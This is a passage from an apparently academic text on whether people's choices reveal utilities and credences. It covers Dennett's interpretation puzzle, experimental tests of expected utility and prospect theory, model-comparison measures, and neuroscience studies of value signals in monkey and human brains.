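Dennett thinks indeterminacy can go further than a change of scale. He imagines two interpreters who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their predictions of her behaviour are equally good overall, but they disagree about whether she will kill herself. He holds that there may be no deeper fact about which interpreter has described her real beliefs. Each has found a real pattern, and they disagree about which parts of her behaviour are noise.

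What Ella does will show whose prediction was right, but it may not settle even so serious a disagreement about how to interpret her. Suppose each interpreter has made 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about her and been right 900 times, and they have never both been wrong about the same prediction. They have then disagreed 200 times, and each has been right in 100 of those cases. One more success adds very little to such a record, and the interpreter who got it wrong already expected to be wrong one time in ten. Before the event, a friend who knew the record would have no reason to trust one interpreter over the other, so he would have to take the danger seriously whichever description of Ella he preferred.

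The tie lasts only if nobody can find a rule for when each interpreter is right, and only if both are right exactly equally often. If the first tends to be right when Ella is with her family and the second when she is at work, a third could combine their methods and do better than both. If one is right in 55 per cent of their disagreements and the other in 45 per cent, the odds on which is which would typically reach 1,000 to 1 after about 350 disagreements. With enough evidence, any constant difference in how often they are right would show.

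Ella's life may not contain that many cases, and if we count what she would have done in other situations, we have to decide which situations matter. One interpreter might be better at predicting her ordinary days and the other at predicting her crises. One might also have a shorter description and the other a more accurate one, like Jones and Brown with the dots. With more evidence we could measure these differences precisely, but we would still have to decide how to weigh them. So Dennett's case can be stable if the interpreters are good at different things, but not if the only question is who predicts better on an agreed set of occasions.

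Even then, there is evidence besides how well each attribution predicts Ella's actions. She may have told a doctor what she intends, or written to a friend, and her mood and sleep may have changed. Two attributions that predict her actions equally well might differ greatly in how well they explain this other evidence. Dennett can answer that they might explain it equally well too, and nothing in the logic of interpretation rules that out. But he has only described a possibility, and showing that anyone is in Ella's position would require a detailed record of a real person and two worked-out interpretations of it.

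## How well the optimiser model fits people

By Dennett's criterion, the optimiser model captures a real pattern in a person's choices if it lets us describe those choices in fewer bits than listing them in full would take. Researchers have mostly tested the model with gambles, because they can state the prizes and chances exactly. Some have looked for choices that no utility function could explain, and others have measured how much of people's behaviour the model predicts.

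### Choices that no utility function allows

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to expected utility theory in 1953. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave versions of it to students and university teachers in Israel. The prizes were imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. The percentages in brackets show how many people chose each option.

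| Problem | People | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing (18%) | 2,400 for certain (82%) |
| 2 | 72 | 33% chance of 2,500 (83%) | 34% chance of 2,400 (17%) |
| 3 | 95 | 80% chance of 4,000 (20%) | 3,000 for certain (80%) |
| 4 | 95 | 20% chance of 4,000 (65%) | 25% chance of 3,000 (35%) |

In the first two problems, 61 per cent of people took the certain 2,400 and then the chance of 2,500. To see why no utility function allows this, set the utility of winning nothing at 0, since the zero point is arbitrary. If someone who maximises expected utility takes the certain 2,400, then

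U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.66 × U(2,400).

Subtracting 0.66 × U(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34 × U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500).

But if she prefers the chance of 2,500 in Problem 2, then

0.33 × U(2,500) > 0.34 × U(2,400).

These can't both be true, however much she values money. Problems 3 and 4 produce the same contradiction. Taking the certain 3,000 implies that its utility is more than 0.8 of the utility of 4,000, and taking the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 implies that it is less. Problem 4 is Problem 3 with every chance of winning divided by four, so by the independence axiom people should make the same choice in both.

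Random mistakes don't explain why 61 per cent of people gave the common pair of answers. Someone with a utility function that favours the certain 2,400 should also favour the 34 per cent chance of 2,400, so she would give that pair only if she slipped on the second problem and not on the first. If people slip independently and equally often on both problems, at most a quarter of them would do this.

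The choices were hypothetical, so nobody won any money, and Kahneman and Tversky accept that this raises doubts about the results. They assume that people often know how they would choose and that the participants had no reason to hide it. They also found essentially the same pattern among students and university teachers in Stockholm and Michigan.

We could save the model by supposing that winning nothing feels worse to someone who has turned down a guaranteed prize. "Nothing" would then count as two outcomes with different utilities. As with the shopper who enjoys a large percentage discount, this explanation is testable only if we say in advance when people will feel the extra disappointment.

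Other results are harder to accommodate, because people chose differently when Kahneman and Tversky changed only the description of a choice. In one problem, a game has a 75 per cent chance of ending at once. If it continues, the player gets whichever option she chose before it started, either 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Overall, she is choosing between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, as in Problem 4. Yet 78 per cent of 141 people chose the 3,000, compared with 35 per cent in Problem 4.

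In another pair of problems, one group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84 per cent took the certain option, but in the second only 31 per cent did. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 53 people in every 100 would have answered differently under the other wording.

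Someone who gives the common answers to Allais's problems may still rank all gambles consistently, though not by expected utility. But if she ranks the same gamble differently under different descriptions, we can't describe her as having one ranking of gambles by their prizes and chances.

### Prospect theory

To explain these results, Kahneman and Tversky kept the form of the expected utility formula and changed both kinds of number in it. In prospect theory, a person values gains and losses relative to a reference point, which is usually what she has now. Each value is then multiplied by a "decision weight", which depends on the probability but need not equal it. If a gamble offers x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, its value is

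V = π(p) × v(x) + π(q) × v(y),

where v gives the value of each gain or loss and π gives the decision weights. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, and each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before. Most probabilities get a weight smaller than themselves, but very small ones get a larger weight. This would explain why 72 per cent of people preferred a one in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5, while 83 per cent preferred losing 5 to a one in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000.

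Some invented numbers show how the theory applies to Problems 3 and 4. Suppose 4,000 has a value of 1 and 3,000 has a value of 0.8, and chances of 80, 25 and 20 per cent have weights of 0.6, 0.29 and 0.26. In Problem 3 the certain 3,000 scores 0.8 and the gamble scores 0.6. In Problem 4 the chance of 3,000 scores 0.29 × 0.8, or about 0.23, and the chance of 4,000 scores 0.26. The choice changes because going from certainty to an 80 per cent chance reduces the weight by 40 per cent, while going from 25 to 20 per cent reduces it by only about 10 per cent.

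Decision weights differ from credences. Anna's credence that a fair coin will land heads may be 0.5, but Kahneman and Tversky think that the weight she gives to an even chance of a prize is probably less than 0.5. In their theory, the common answers to Problems 1 and 2 imply that the weights for chances of 66 and 34 per cent add up to less than 1. Treating these weights as credences would imply that people disbelieved the chances they had just read. Prospect theory therefore needs a credence, or a stated probability, as well as a weight.

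Under the theory, people can also make inconsistent choices, such as ones that break transitivity, which they would want to correct if they noticed the inconsistency. Kahneman and Tversky expect such choices when people have no chance to discover the problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised the theory into cumulative prospect theory, which economists still test against expected utility theory.

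Neither theory reconciles all of a person's behaviour. Kahneman and Tversky describe experiments, with both real and imaginary gambles, in which people generally chose one gamble over another but offered a higher price for the one they had rejected. We wanted the credence we infer from Anna's bets to explain what she packs and says as well, but in these experiments even two ways of asking which gamble someone values more gave opposite answers.

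### Consistency with any utility function

A person could break the expected utility formula and still maximise some other utility function. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested for this with 1,182 adults from a survey panel representing the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices online. In each round, a line on a graph showed the ways they could divide points between a blue account and a red one. The computer would choose one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account would count. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid a euro for every four points earned in it.

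Suppose one line lets Anna have up to 100 blue points or 50 red points, or a mixture, and she takes 20 blue and 40 red. The next line lets her have up to 50 blue or 100 red, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. On each line, she could have bought the mixture she chose on the other with 80 per cent of her budget and used the rest to add points to both accounts. Each choice therefore implies that she prefers it to the other, so no utility function that rises with the number of points fits both choices.

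The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a person's choices contain no contradictions of this kind, including ones that run through a chain of several choices, some utility function fits them all. He also scored inconsistent choices by the largest fraction to which we can shrink all the person's budgets so that the contradictions disappear. Consistent choices score 1, and Anna's two choices would score 0.8.

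Choi and colleagues found an average score of 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated people who picked points on the lines at random. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, but only about 5 per cent of the simulated people did. One economist had suggested a stricter threshold of 0.95 for treating people as utility maximisers, and 45.2 per cent of the real participants met it. Only 22.8 per cent had no contradictions in their choices, though all of the simulated people had some. So most people don't exactly maximise any utility function, but they come much closer than they would by choosing at random.

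A high score doesn't show that someone chose sensibly. A person who put every point in the blue account would score 1, although the red account was just as likely to pay and often offered more points. To detect choices like these, Choi and colleagues added an imaginary copy of each person's choices with the accounts swapped, since the swap should make no difference to that person. The average score fell to 0.733. We can't compare this directly with the 0.659 for random choosers, because adding swapped copies of their choices can lower their scores too and can never raise them.

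A high score also doesn't show that someone calculated anything. A person who always split the points equally would score 1 by following a simple rule. An equal split also guarantees the same payment whichever account the computer picks. Choi and colleagues found that many people's choices fit preferences that make this certainty especially attractive, which suggests that even fairly consistent people may not maximise expected utility.

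The scores seem to capture something that lasts beyond the experiment. Among households with similar income and education, a score one standard deviation higher for the person managing the finances was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. The association changed little when the researchers allowed for other likely causes, such as past income, though it doesn't prove that consistent choices make people richer.

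### Tests that almost any choices would pass

Choi and colleagues' test was hard to pass by luck because the lines crossed one another in many places. Ordinary shopping is often a much weaker test. Suppose Anna's income rises every year, prices stay the same and she spends everything she earns. She can always afford what she bought in earlier years but could never have afforded her later purchases before, so her choices can't contradict one another even if she shops at random. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, observe that when people's purchases pass the test, it is hard to tell whether the theory has succeeded or almost any purchases would have passed.

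They use a measure by the economist Reinhard Selten to tell the difference. It is

m = r − a,

where r is the proportion of people whose behaviour fits the theory and a is the proportion of all possible behaviour that would fit it. If everyone passes a test that 95 per cent of possible choices would pass, m is only 0.05. In the Dutch experiment only 22.8 per cent of people had no contradictions, but almost no random choices would have passed, so m is about 0.23. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large survey of Spanish consumers, and report that it can radically change our view of how well the theory does.

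A theory can do better than chance on Selten's measure and still not compress the data. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) shows this with an experiment in which 96 people planned their moves in a two-player game. Each person decided whether to cooperate if she went first, and how she would reply to cooperation and betrayal if she went second. There are 2³ = 8 possible plans, so specifying one takes 3 bits.

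In one model, each person maximises her own winnings. Given how often second players cooperated, only one of the eight plans is consistent with this model, and 13 of the 96 people chose it. Random choice would have produced about 12. In another model, a person also gives some weight to what she would win if everybody acted as she does. Three of the eight plans are consistent with this model, and 53 people chose one of them. The proportion of people who chose a consistent plan minus the proportion of plans that are consistent gives m = 0.552 − 0.375 = 0.177.

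But when Cueva turned the second model into a code, it took about 3.2 bits per person, more than listing each person's plan would take. The code treated every plan outside the permitted three as equally unlikely. Allowing for mistakes, with serious ones less probable than minor ones, shortened the code to about 2.7 bits. So by Dennett's criterion the model captured a pattern, but only once it included a description of how people go wrong. With the same allowance for mistakes, the model of pure self-interest still took more than 3 bits.

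### The price of a better fit

A model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, usually fits a person's past choices better, but a two-part description must also state those parameters. Statisticians often count ½ log₂(n) bits for each parameter, where n is the number of choices. They use this length because the error in estimating a parameter from n choices typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and stating the parameter more precisely than that isn't useful.

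Suppose, as an invented example, that someone makes a series of choices between two options. The optimiser model has two parameters, one for how quickly the utility of money levels off and one for how often she makes a mistake, and it predicts 80 per cent of her choices. A rival model with six parameters, including one for mistakes, predicts 85 per cent. We get these totals in bits if we use the most compact code for each model's wrong predictions, as we did with the bar-code frames.

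| | 50 choices | 200 choices |
|---|---|---|
| List of the choices | 50 | 200 |
| Optimiser model | 36.1 for errors + 5.6 for parameters = 41.7 | 144.4 + 7.6 = 152.0 |
| Rival | 30.5 for errors + 16.9 for parameters = 47.4 | 122.0 + 22.9 = 144.9 |

The optimiser model gives a shorter description than its rival over 50 choices but a longer one over 200, and the two are equal at about 125. This happens without any change in the person, because the rival's extra accuracy shortens the description a little with every choice, while the length needed to state its extra parameters grows much more slowly. Both descriptions are shorter than the list at both 50 and 200 choices, so both models describe real patterns, and which is better depends on how much of her behaviour we want to describe.

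The penalty for each parameter is only a rough guide to a model's flexibility, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in what they could fit. Cueva compares two-parameter versions of expected utility theory and a theory in which people value money in proportion to its amount but weight the probabilities. Both expected utility parameters affect how sharply the utility function bends, so changing one can have much the same effect as changing the other. In the other theory, one parameter controls the bend of the weighting curve and the other controls its height, so that theory can match a much wider range of behaviour.

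Cueva simulated people who maximised expected utility, with some random error, when valuing 50 gambles. A standard method that penalises theories by their number of parameters identified the right theory in only 48 per cent of simulations, because the more flexible theory could also fit the errors. When he penalised each theory by the range of behaviour it could fit, the success rate rose to 99 per cent. For 50 observations, the standard penalty would be about 5.6 bits for each theory, while Cueva's penalties were equivalent to about 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 bits for the more flexible theory.

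When Cueva reanalysed an earlier experiment on how people value gambles, his method favoured fairly simple models with weighted probabilities over more elaborate versions of prospect theory. For those people and those gambles, describing how they treated probabilities was apparently more useful than adding a detailed account of how they valued money. This doesn't mean that expected utility theory describes people better, since it doesn't weight probabilities in this way.

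### How much of the predictable behaviour a theory captures

Predicting 80 per cent of someone's choices may be poor or excellent, depending on how well anyone could have done. If people give different answers to the same question, no rule based only on the question can predict them all. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), the economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues therefore compare a theory's errors with those of a simple baseline rule and those of the best possible rule:

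completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

Suppose we want to predict the guaranteed sum that people find exactly as good as a gamble. If the average error is 100 for the baseline, 40 for the theory and 25 for the best possible rule, the theory achieves 60 points of a possible 75-point reduction in error, or 80 per cent. Researchers can estimate the best possible rule's error from the data, for example with a flexible machine-learning program. The percentage depends on which gambles people see and what information the rules may use, so a theory could be nearly complete for one set of gambles and much less complete for another.

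*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that a popular version of prospect theory has high completeness for the values people put on gambles with two possible prizes. But perhaps it could have fitted almost any answers. To test this, Fudenberg and colleagues fit a theory to invented behaviour and measure how badly it does. They call this the theory's restrictiveness, and in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) they recommend reporting it alongside completeness. Ideally, a theory fits what people do but not most of what they might have done. In practice, theories that score higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other.

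Selten's measure would not work well here, because a formula with a few parameters can exactly produce only a vanishingly small share of all possible sets of answers. Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that every such formula would count as maximally restrictive, even one that could come very close to almost any set of answers.

Einsiedler also objects to choosing the parameters after seeing the data. Economists who use prospect theory already have views about which values are plausible, and someone predicting a new group would have to rely on those views. She drew parameters at random from the range found in earlier studies, instead of fitting them to the people she wanted to predict, and asked how complete each theory remained.

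| Theory | Completeness kept without fitting |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 85% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 66% |
| Disappointment aversion | 3% |

Disappointment aversion is a theory in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of what they expected. It may fit people's choices well after the event, but in this test the earlier estimates were almost no help in predicting what new people would choose. The 85 per cent for expected utility theory is a share of what that theory achieves when fitted, so it doesn't mean that the theory predicted better than prospect theory. Cumulative prospect theory was the only one of the three that no other theory beat on both completeness and restrictiveness. It was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete.

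Einsiedler found that the formulas excluded little conceivable behaviour, and that most of the restriction came from the parameter values. A formula that we refit for each person may therefore only redescribe her behaviour, without identifying a real pattern. If parameter values estimated on some people predict what others do, the pattern extends to cases we haven't observed. The earlier estimates worked less well for losses than for gains, so the pattern doesn't extend equally to both. The parameter ranges for expected utility and disappointment aversion also could not reproduce how much individuals differed.

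### Where the optimiser model fails, and what replaces it

In many everyday choices, the optimiser model and prospect theory make the same prediction. Suppose Anna's reference point is getting wet, and she values staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 5 and staying dry without one at 10. Suppose she also gives chances of 40, 60 and 90 per cent the weights 0.37, 0.47 and 0.71. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 for certain.

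| Chance of rain | Leaving it: expected utility | Leaving it: prospect theory | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3.7 | both: take it |
| 40% | 6 | 4.7 | leave it; take it |
| 10% | 9 | 7.1 | both: leave it |

The theories disagree only in the middle row, where the options are close and one is certain. The optimiser model is therefore most useful when one option is clearly better. It is least reliable when a certain option competes with a slightly better gamble, when very small chances matter, or when a change of wording turns a gain into a loss. An experimenter who chooses such cases will find many more failures than we would see in an ordinary week, while a set of easy choices would make the model look better than it is.

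With enough data, researchers can look for a better formula without inventing one first. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices between about 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict them. Some networks had to use the form of expected utility theory or prospect theory, but could learn any shape for the theory's curves. Others could let the value of one gamble depend on what else was on offer, and with this much data they predicted better. The most accurate model that was still interpretable combined two utility functions with two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depended on the pair of gambles.

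This model keeps something like utilities and probabilities, but a person no longer has a single utility function for every choice. That is a problem for someone who wants to infer her lasting desires from the formula, but less so for a constructivist, who can accept a longer description if it avoids enough errors.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a model that departs much further from the formula. Binz and colleagues built it by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models did. Its design does not include utilities or credences, although it might have learned to use something like them.

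Critics doubt that Centaur explains how people think. Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that it can recall strings of digits far longer than anyone could hold in short-term memory, so its accuracy on the original experiments doesn't show that it shares people's limits. It is also hard to judge how much Centaur compresses people's choices, because that depends on which of its 70 billion parameters we count as part of the description. Together they take up far more space than the choices themselves, but most of them encode general knowledge of language, which we might reasonably assume anyone receiving the description already has.

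## Looking for utilities and probabilities in the brain

Researchers can fit a utility function and a probability function to a person's choices without learning whether anything in her head corresponds to them. Neuroscientists have tried to find out by recording the activity of brain cells during choices, and by altering that activity. A result could meet any of three standards:

- **Correlation.** Some activity in the brain rises and falls with how much the person wants an outcome, or with how likely she thinks it is.
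- **Structure.** The activity also behaves as the theory requires. For utilities, one scale should cover every kind of outcome, and an outcome should keep its place on that scale whatever else is on offer. For credences, the quantities should combine by the laws of probability and shouldn't depend on what the person wants.
- **Intervention.** When someone alters the activity, choices change in the way the theory predicts.

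A correlation between brain activity and an animal's utilities is weak evidence by itself that the brain represents those utilities. Scientists infer the utilities from the animal's choices, so anything that influences the choices will tend to correlate with the utilities too. A monkey may look longer at a juice it likes and reach for it faster, so the activity of cells that control its gaze or its arm could also correlate with the juice's utility.

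### Monkeys choosing between juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. In one session, the animal's choices implied that a drop of juice A was worth 4.1 drops of juice B. The activity of some cells varied with the value of one of the juices on offer. The activity of others varied with the value of whichever juice the animal chose, so they were about as active when it took one drop of A as when it took four of B. Neither the amount of juice alone nor its taste alone could explain this. The cells' activity also didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so they weren't simply preparing an eye movement.

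In a later experiment, reported in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that a cell's response to one juice usually didn't depend on which juice was the alternative. This is part of what the structure standard requires, and it would help to explain why preferences are transitive, because an animal's preferences among juices can't be circular if each juice keeps the same value in every pairing.

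The optimiser model also needs the relative distances between utilities to be meaningful. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured these distances in two monkeys with a method much like Ramsey's. They set the utility of 0.1 ml of juice at 0 and of 1.2 ml at 1, then looked for the certain amount that an animal valued as much as a gamble with an even chance of either. On one day this was 0.76 ml, which therefore had a utility of 0.5. Repeating this step gave a utility curve that was shallow for small amounts, steep in the middle and shallow again for large amounts. The curve predicted well how the animals would value 12 new gambles.

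They then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons, cells that respond when a reward is better than expected. The monkeys made no choices in this part. They saw one of three signals, each of which meant an equal chance of getting either of two amounts of juice.

| Possible amounts | Average | Surprise when the larger amount came | Slope of the utility curve | Size of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
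| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.15 ml | shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.15 ml | steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | 0.15 ml | shallow | 0.6 |

The cells' response was about twice as large where an extra 0.15 ml of juice added the most utility. If the cells responded to amounts of juice, the three surprises should have had equal effects. But when the monkeys received less than they expected, the cells as a group showed no significant relationship with utility. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that these cells fire so rarely at rest that they have little room to slow down. The response also depends on what the animal expected, so it corresponds to a difference between two utilities rather than the utility of an outcome. And because the animals weren't choosing, the recordings don't show that this signal guides choice.

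### Values that change with the alternatives

Other recordings fit the structure standard less well. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, cite a 1999 experiment in which cells responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. They think most later findings also show some dependence on the alternatives. For instance, when an animal sees two offers in turn, the response to the second reflects the difference in value between them. That response looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a utility is supposed to be an input to one.

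Part of this dependence follows a simple rule. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) reports that a cell that encodes the value of one juice becomes more sensitive when the range of values on offer is narrower. Suppose the cells for each juice fire between 5 and 25 times a second, and one juice comes in a wider range of values than the other.

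| | Juice A | Juice B |
|---|---|---|
| Range of values on offer | 0 to 10 | 0 to 5 |
| Extra spikes per second for each unit of value | 2 | 4 |
| Value when the cells fire 15 times a second | 5 | 2.5 |

If the rest of the brain compared the firing rates directly, the animal would treat an offer of A worth 5 and an offer of B worth 2.5 as equally good. Utility theory lets us change the unit for all outcomes at once, but here each juice has its own unit. Yet Rustichini and colleagues found that changing the ranges didn't change the monkeys' preferences, and concluded that the brain corrects for the adaptation before the monkey chooses. If they are right, there may be a common scale somewhere in the circuit, but we can't read a utility off the firing rate of one of these cells.

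### Altering the signal

Value signals might serve learning, attention or emotion and play no part in choosing. To test this, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed electric currents into the orbitofrontal cortex of three monkeys (*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*). A current excites every cell near the electrode, and the cells that encode the values of different juices lie side by side, so the researchers couldn't raise the value of one juice alone.

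In Ballesta and colleagues' first experiment, two monkeys saw two offers one after the other. A strong current during either offer made them more likely to take the other one (29 sessions for the first offer, 25 for the second). During the second offer, it also made their choices less consistent. The researchers infer that the current disrupted the valuation of the offer on the screen and, during the second offer, the comparison as well. The monkeys didn't abandon more trials under stimulation, so it wasn't making them unable to do the task. But the result doesn't identify what the current disrupted, since interfering with attention or memory might have had the same effect.

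The second experiment tested a more specific prediction, based on the way cells adapt to ranges. A weak current makes all the cells fire slightly more. If it adds two spikes per second to the cells in the table above, it adds one unit of value for juice A but only half a unit for juice B. The monkey should therefore choose A, the juice with the wider range, more often. Over 97 sessions with two monkeys, choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation between the difference in ranges and the size of the shift was moderate (at least 0.34), so other factors also affected the size of the shift. In 33 pairs of sessions, the researchers kept the juices and the electrode the same and changed only the ranges, and the shift usually changed accordingly.

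This experiment is hard to explain if the activity is only a by-product of choosing. It relies on roughly equal numbers of cells for each juice near the electrode, which the researchers could not check in every session. It also supports the intervention standard and counts against one reading of the structure standard, because the prediction works only if the cells don't keep a fixed scale.

Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and found that they chose between goods as before. Their earlier experiment on the outer part gave the same result. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off the region strongly disrupted the animals'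 choices. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both part of the region and the striatum, a deeper structure connected to it, to make such choices. The experiments differed in species, task and exact location, and any of these could matter.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, propose that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. On their account, its wider role is to represent how a task or environment is organised, so that the animal can predict outcomes, including their value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), a review, still presents the theory that the region signals value as a serious account, with evidence going back decades.

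### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does. A thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without putting a value on either. Someone looking for a flat might pick the one in the best neighbourhood and consider the rent only if two flats were in equally good neighbourhoods. Rules like these reproduce many of the choices that led to prospect theory, including the common answers to Allais's problems.

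A person could also learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. Hayden and Niv describe programs that learn by trial and error and store only a tendency to perform each action. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The program would then choose as well as any maximiser, but its tendencies wouldn't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

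They cite an experiment in which people learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When later asked to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, the participants tended to choose the losing one. Someone who had learned how good each option was would choose the winning one. The result makes sense if people learned only which option to prefer in each pair, or if they learned each option's value relative to the pair's average. So it is clearer evidence against values on a fixed scale than against inner values of any kind.

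To settle the matter, Hayden and Niv propose showing an animal two offers of 0.1 ml together and checking whether the cells respond as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had done this. It would be a fair test, because both cases promise the same amount of the same drink, so any utility function over amounts has to give them the same value. (It would be less fair with different goods, since a left shoe and a right shoe are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.)

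Hayden and Niv also want to see value signals stay the same when a person's preferences change for reasons unrelated to an option's worth. For example, drawing people's attention to an option can make them prefer it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes as well. A defender of inner values can reply that people now want the option more, so the signal should change. But if we count every change of preference as a change of value, no experiment could distinguish a cell that encodes value from one that encodes preference. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem", and it is the objection about utility as a residue of preference, applied to the brain.

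Their argument is compatible with the stimulation experiment. They can accept that monkeys use values to choose between juices in a laboratory and still deny that monkeys or people normally choose this way. Training may even have encouraged the use of values, since the animals in the dopamine experiment had more than 10,000 trials with each gamble.

### From monkeys to people

Researchers rarely record from single cells in people, so most of the human evidence comes from brain scans. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), a review that questions whether people have a common scale of value, reports that activity in much the same areas reflects how much people value money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In one area, activity also varies with the rate at which they will exchange money for a look at an attractive face. This is the best human evidence for a common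 scale. But each point in a scan combines the activity of many cells, so some could be responding to the money and others to the faces.

Brain injuries provide some human evidence for the intervention standard. Doctors have long associated damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex, with indecision and poor economic decisions, as *Economic and social values in the brain* recounts. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts value maximization in humans*, gave people with such damage a consistency test similar to the one Dutch adults later took online. Their choices contradicted one another more often than other people's did. The region therefore seems to help people choose consistently, but an injury is too crude to show what would happen if one value rose and the rest stayed the same.

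In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2024) found that people and monkeys will both give up some reward to learn in advance what they are going to get, and that they make this trade in very similar ways. In the monkeys, cells in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, combined the value of the information with the value of the reward, and altering activity there influenced the animals' decisions. This supports the idea that the brain values information and reward on a common scale, though the cellular evidence so far comes only from monkeys.

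In WashU's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (2020), Padoa-Schioppa suggests that one circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preference, from restaurant dishes to careers and marriage. The monkey experiments make it reasonable to expect similar signals in people choosing food and drink, but they give us much less reason to expect a single number for the value of a career, which a person may choose only once, after years of talking to others and changing her mind about what matters.

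### Distributions or samples

Most research on probabilities in the brain concerns perception, because experimenters can control how uncertain the evidence is. In *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes*, Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) propose that groups of cells encode whole probability distributions. Each cell responds most to its own preferred value of some quantity, such as the height of a ridge. The most active cells show which height is most likely, and the total activity shows how reliable the evidence is.

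Suppose a person looks at a ridge and touches it. Her sight suggests a height of 50 mm, with a typical error of 1 mm, and her touch suggests 55 mm, with a typical error of 2 mm. If the errors follow a bell curve, Bayes's rule weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its typical error, which gives 1 for sight and 0.25 for touch. The best estimate is

(1 × 50 + 0.25 × 55) / 1.25 = 51 mm.

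If sight produces 100 spikes and touch produces 25, another group of cells can compute the same answer by adding the two patterns, without multiplying or dividing.

*A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex* (Walker, Cotton and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such distributions affect decisions. Monkeys saw a striped pattern and had to choose which of two classes it came from. The tilts in both classes centred on the same angle, but one class had a narrow spread and the other a wide one. The best rule depends on how clearly the animal sees. If the spreads are 3 and 15 degrees and the classes are equally common, an animal with perfect vision should answer "wide" for any tilt more than about 5.5 degrees from the centre. An animal with a typical error of 5 degrees should answer "wide" only when the tilt looks more than about 8.9 degrees from the centre.

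For each trial, the researchers used the activity of many cells in the visual cortex to work out how well each possible tilt would explain that activity. The resulting distribution predicted the monkey's decision better than a single best estimate of the tilt did. It did so even among trials with the same actual tilt, where only the brain activity varied. The experiment meets the correlation standard and part of the structure standard, since uncertainty affected the decisions roughly as it should.

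Some evidence also comes from intervening on the brain. In *Effects of cortical microstimulation on confidence in a perceptual decision* (2014), Fetsch and colleagues had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and sometimes let them opt out for a smaller but certain reward. Applying a current to the part of the brain that processes motion changed both their answers and how often they opted out, much as a change in the dots would have.

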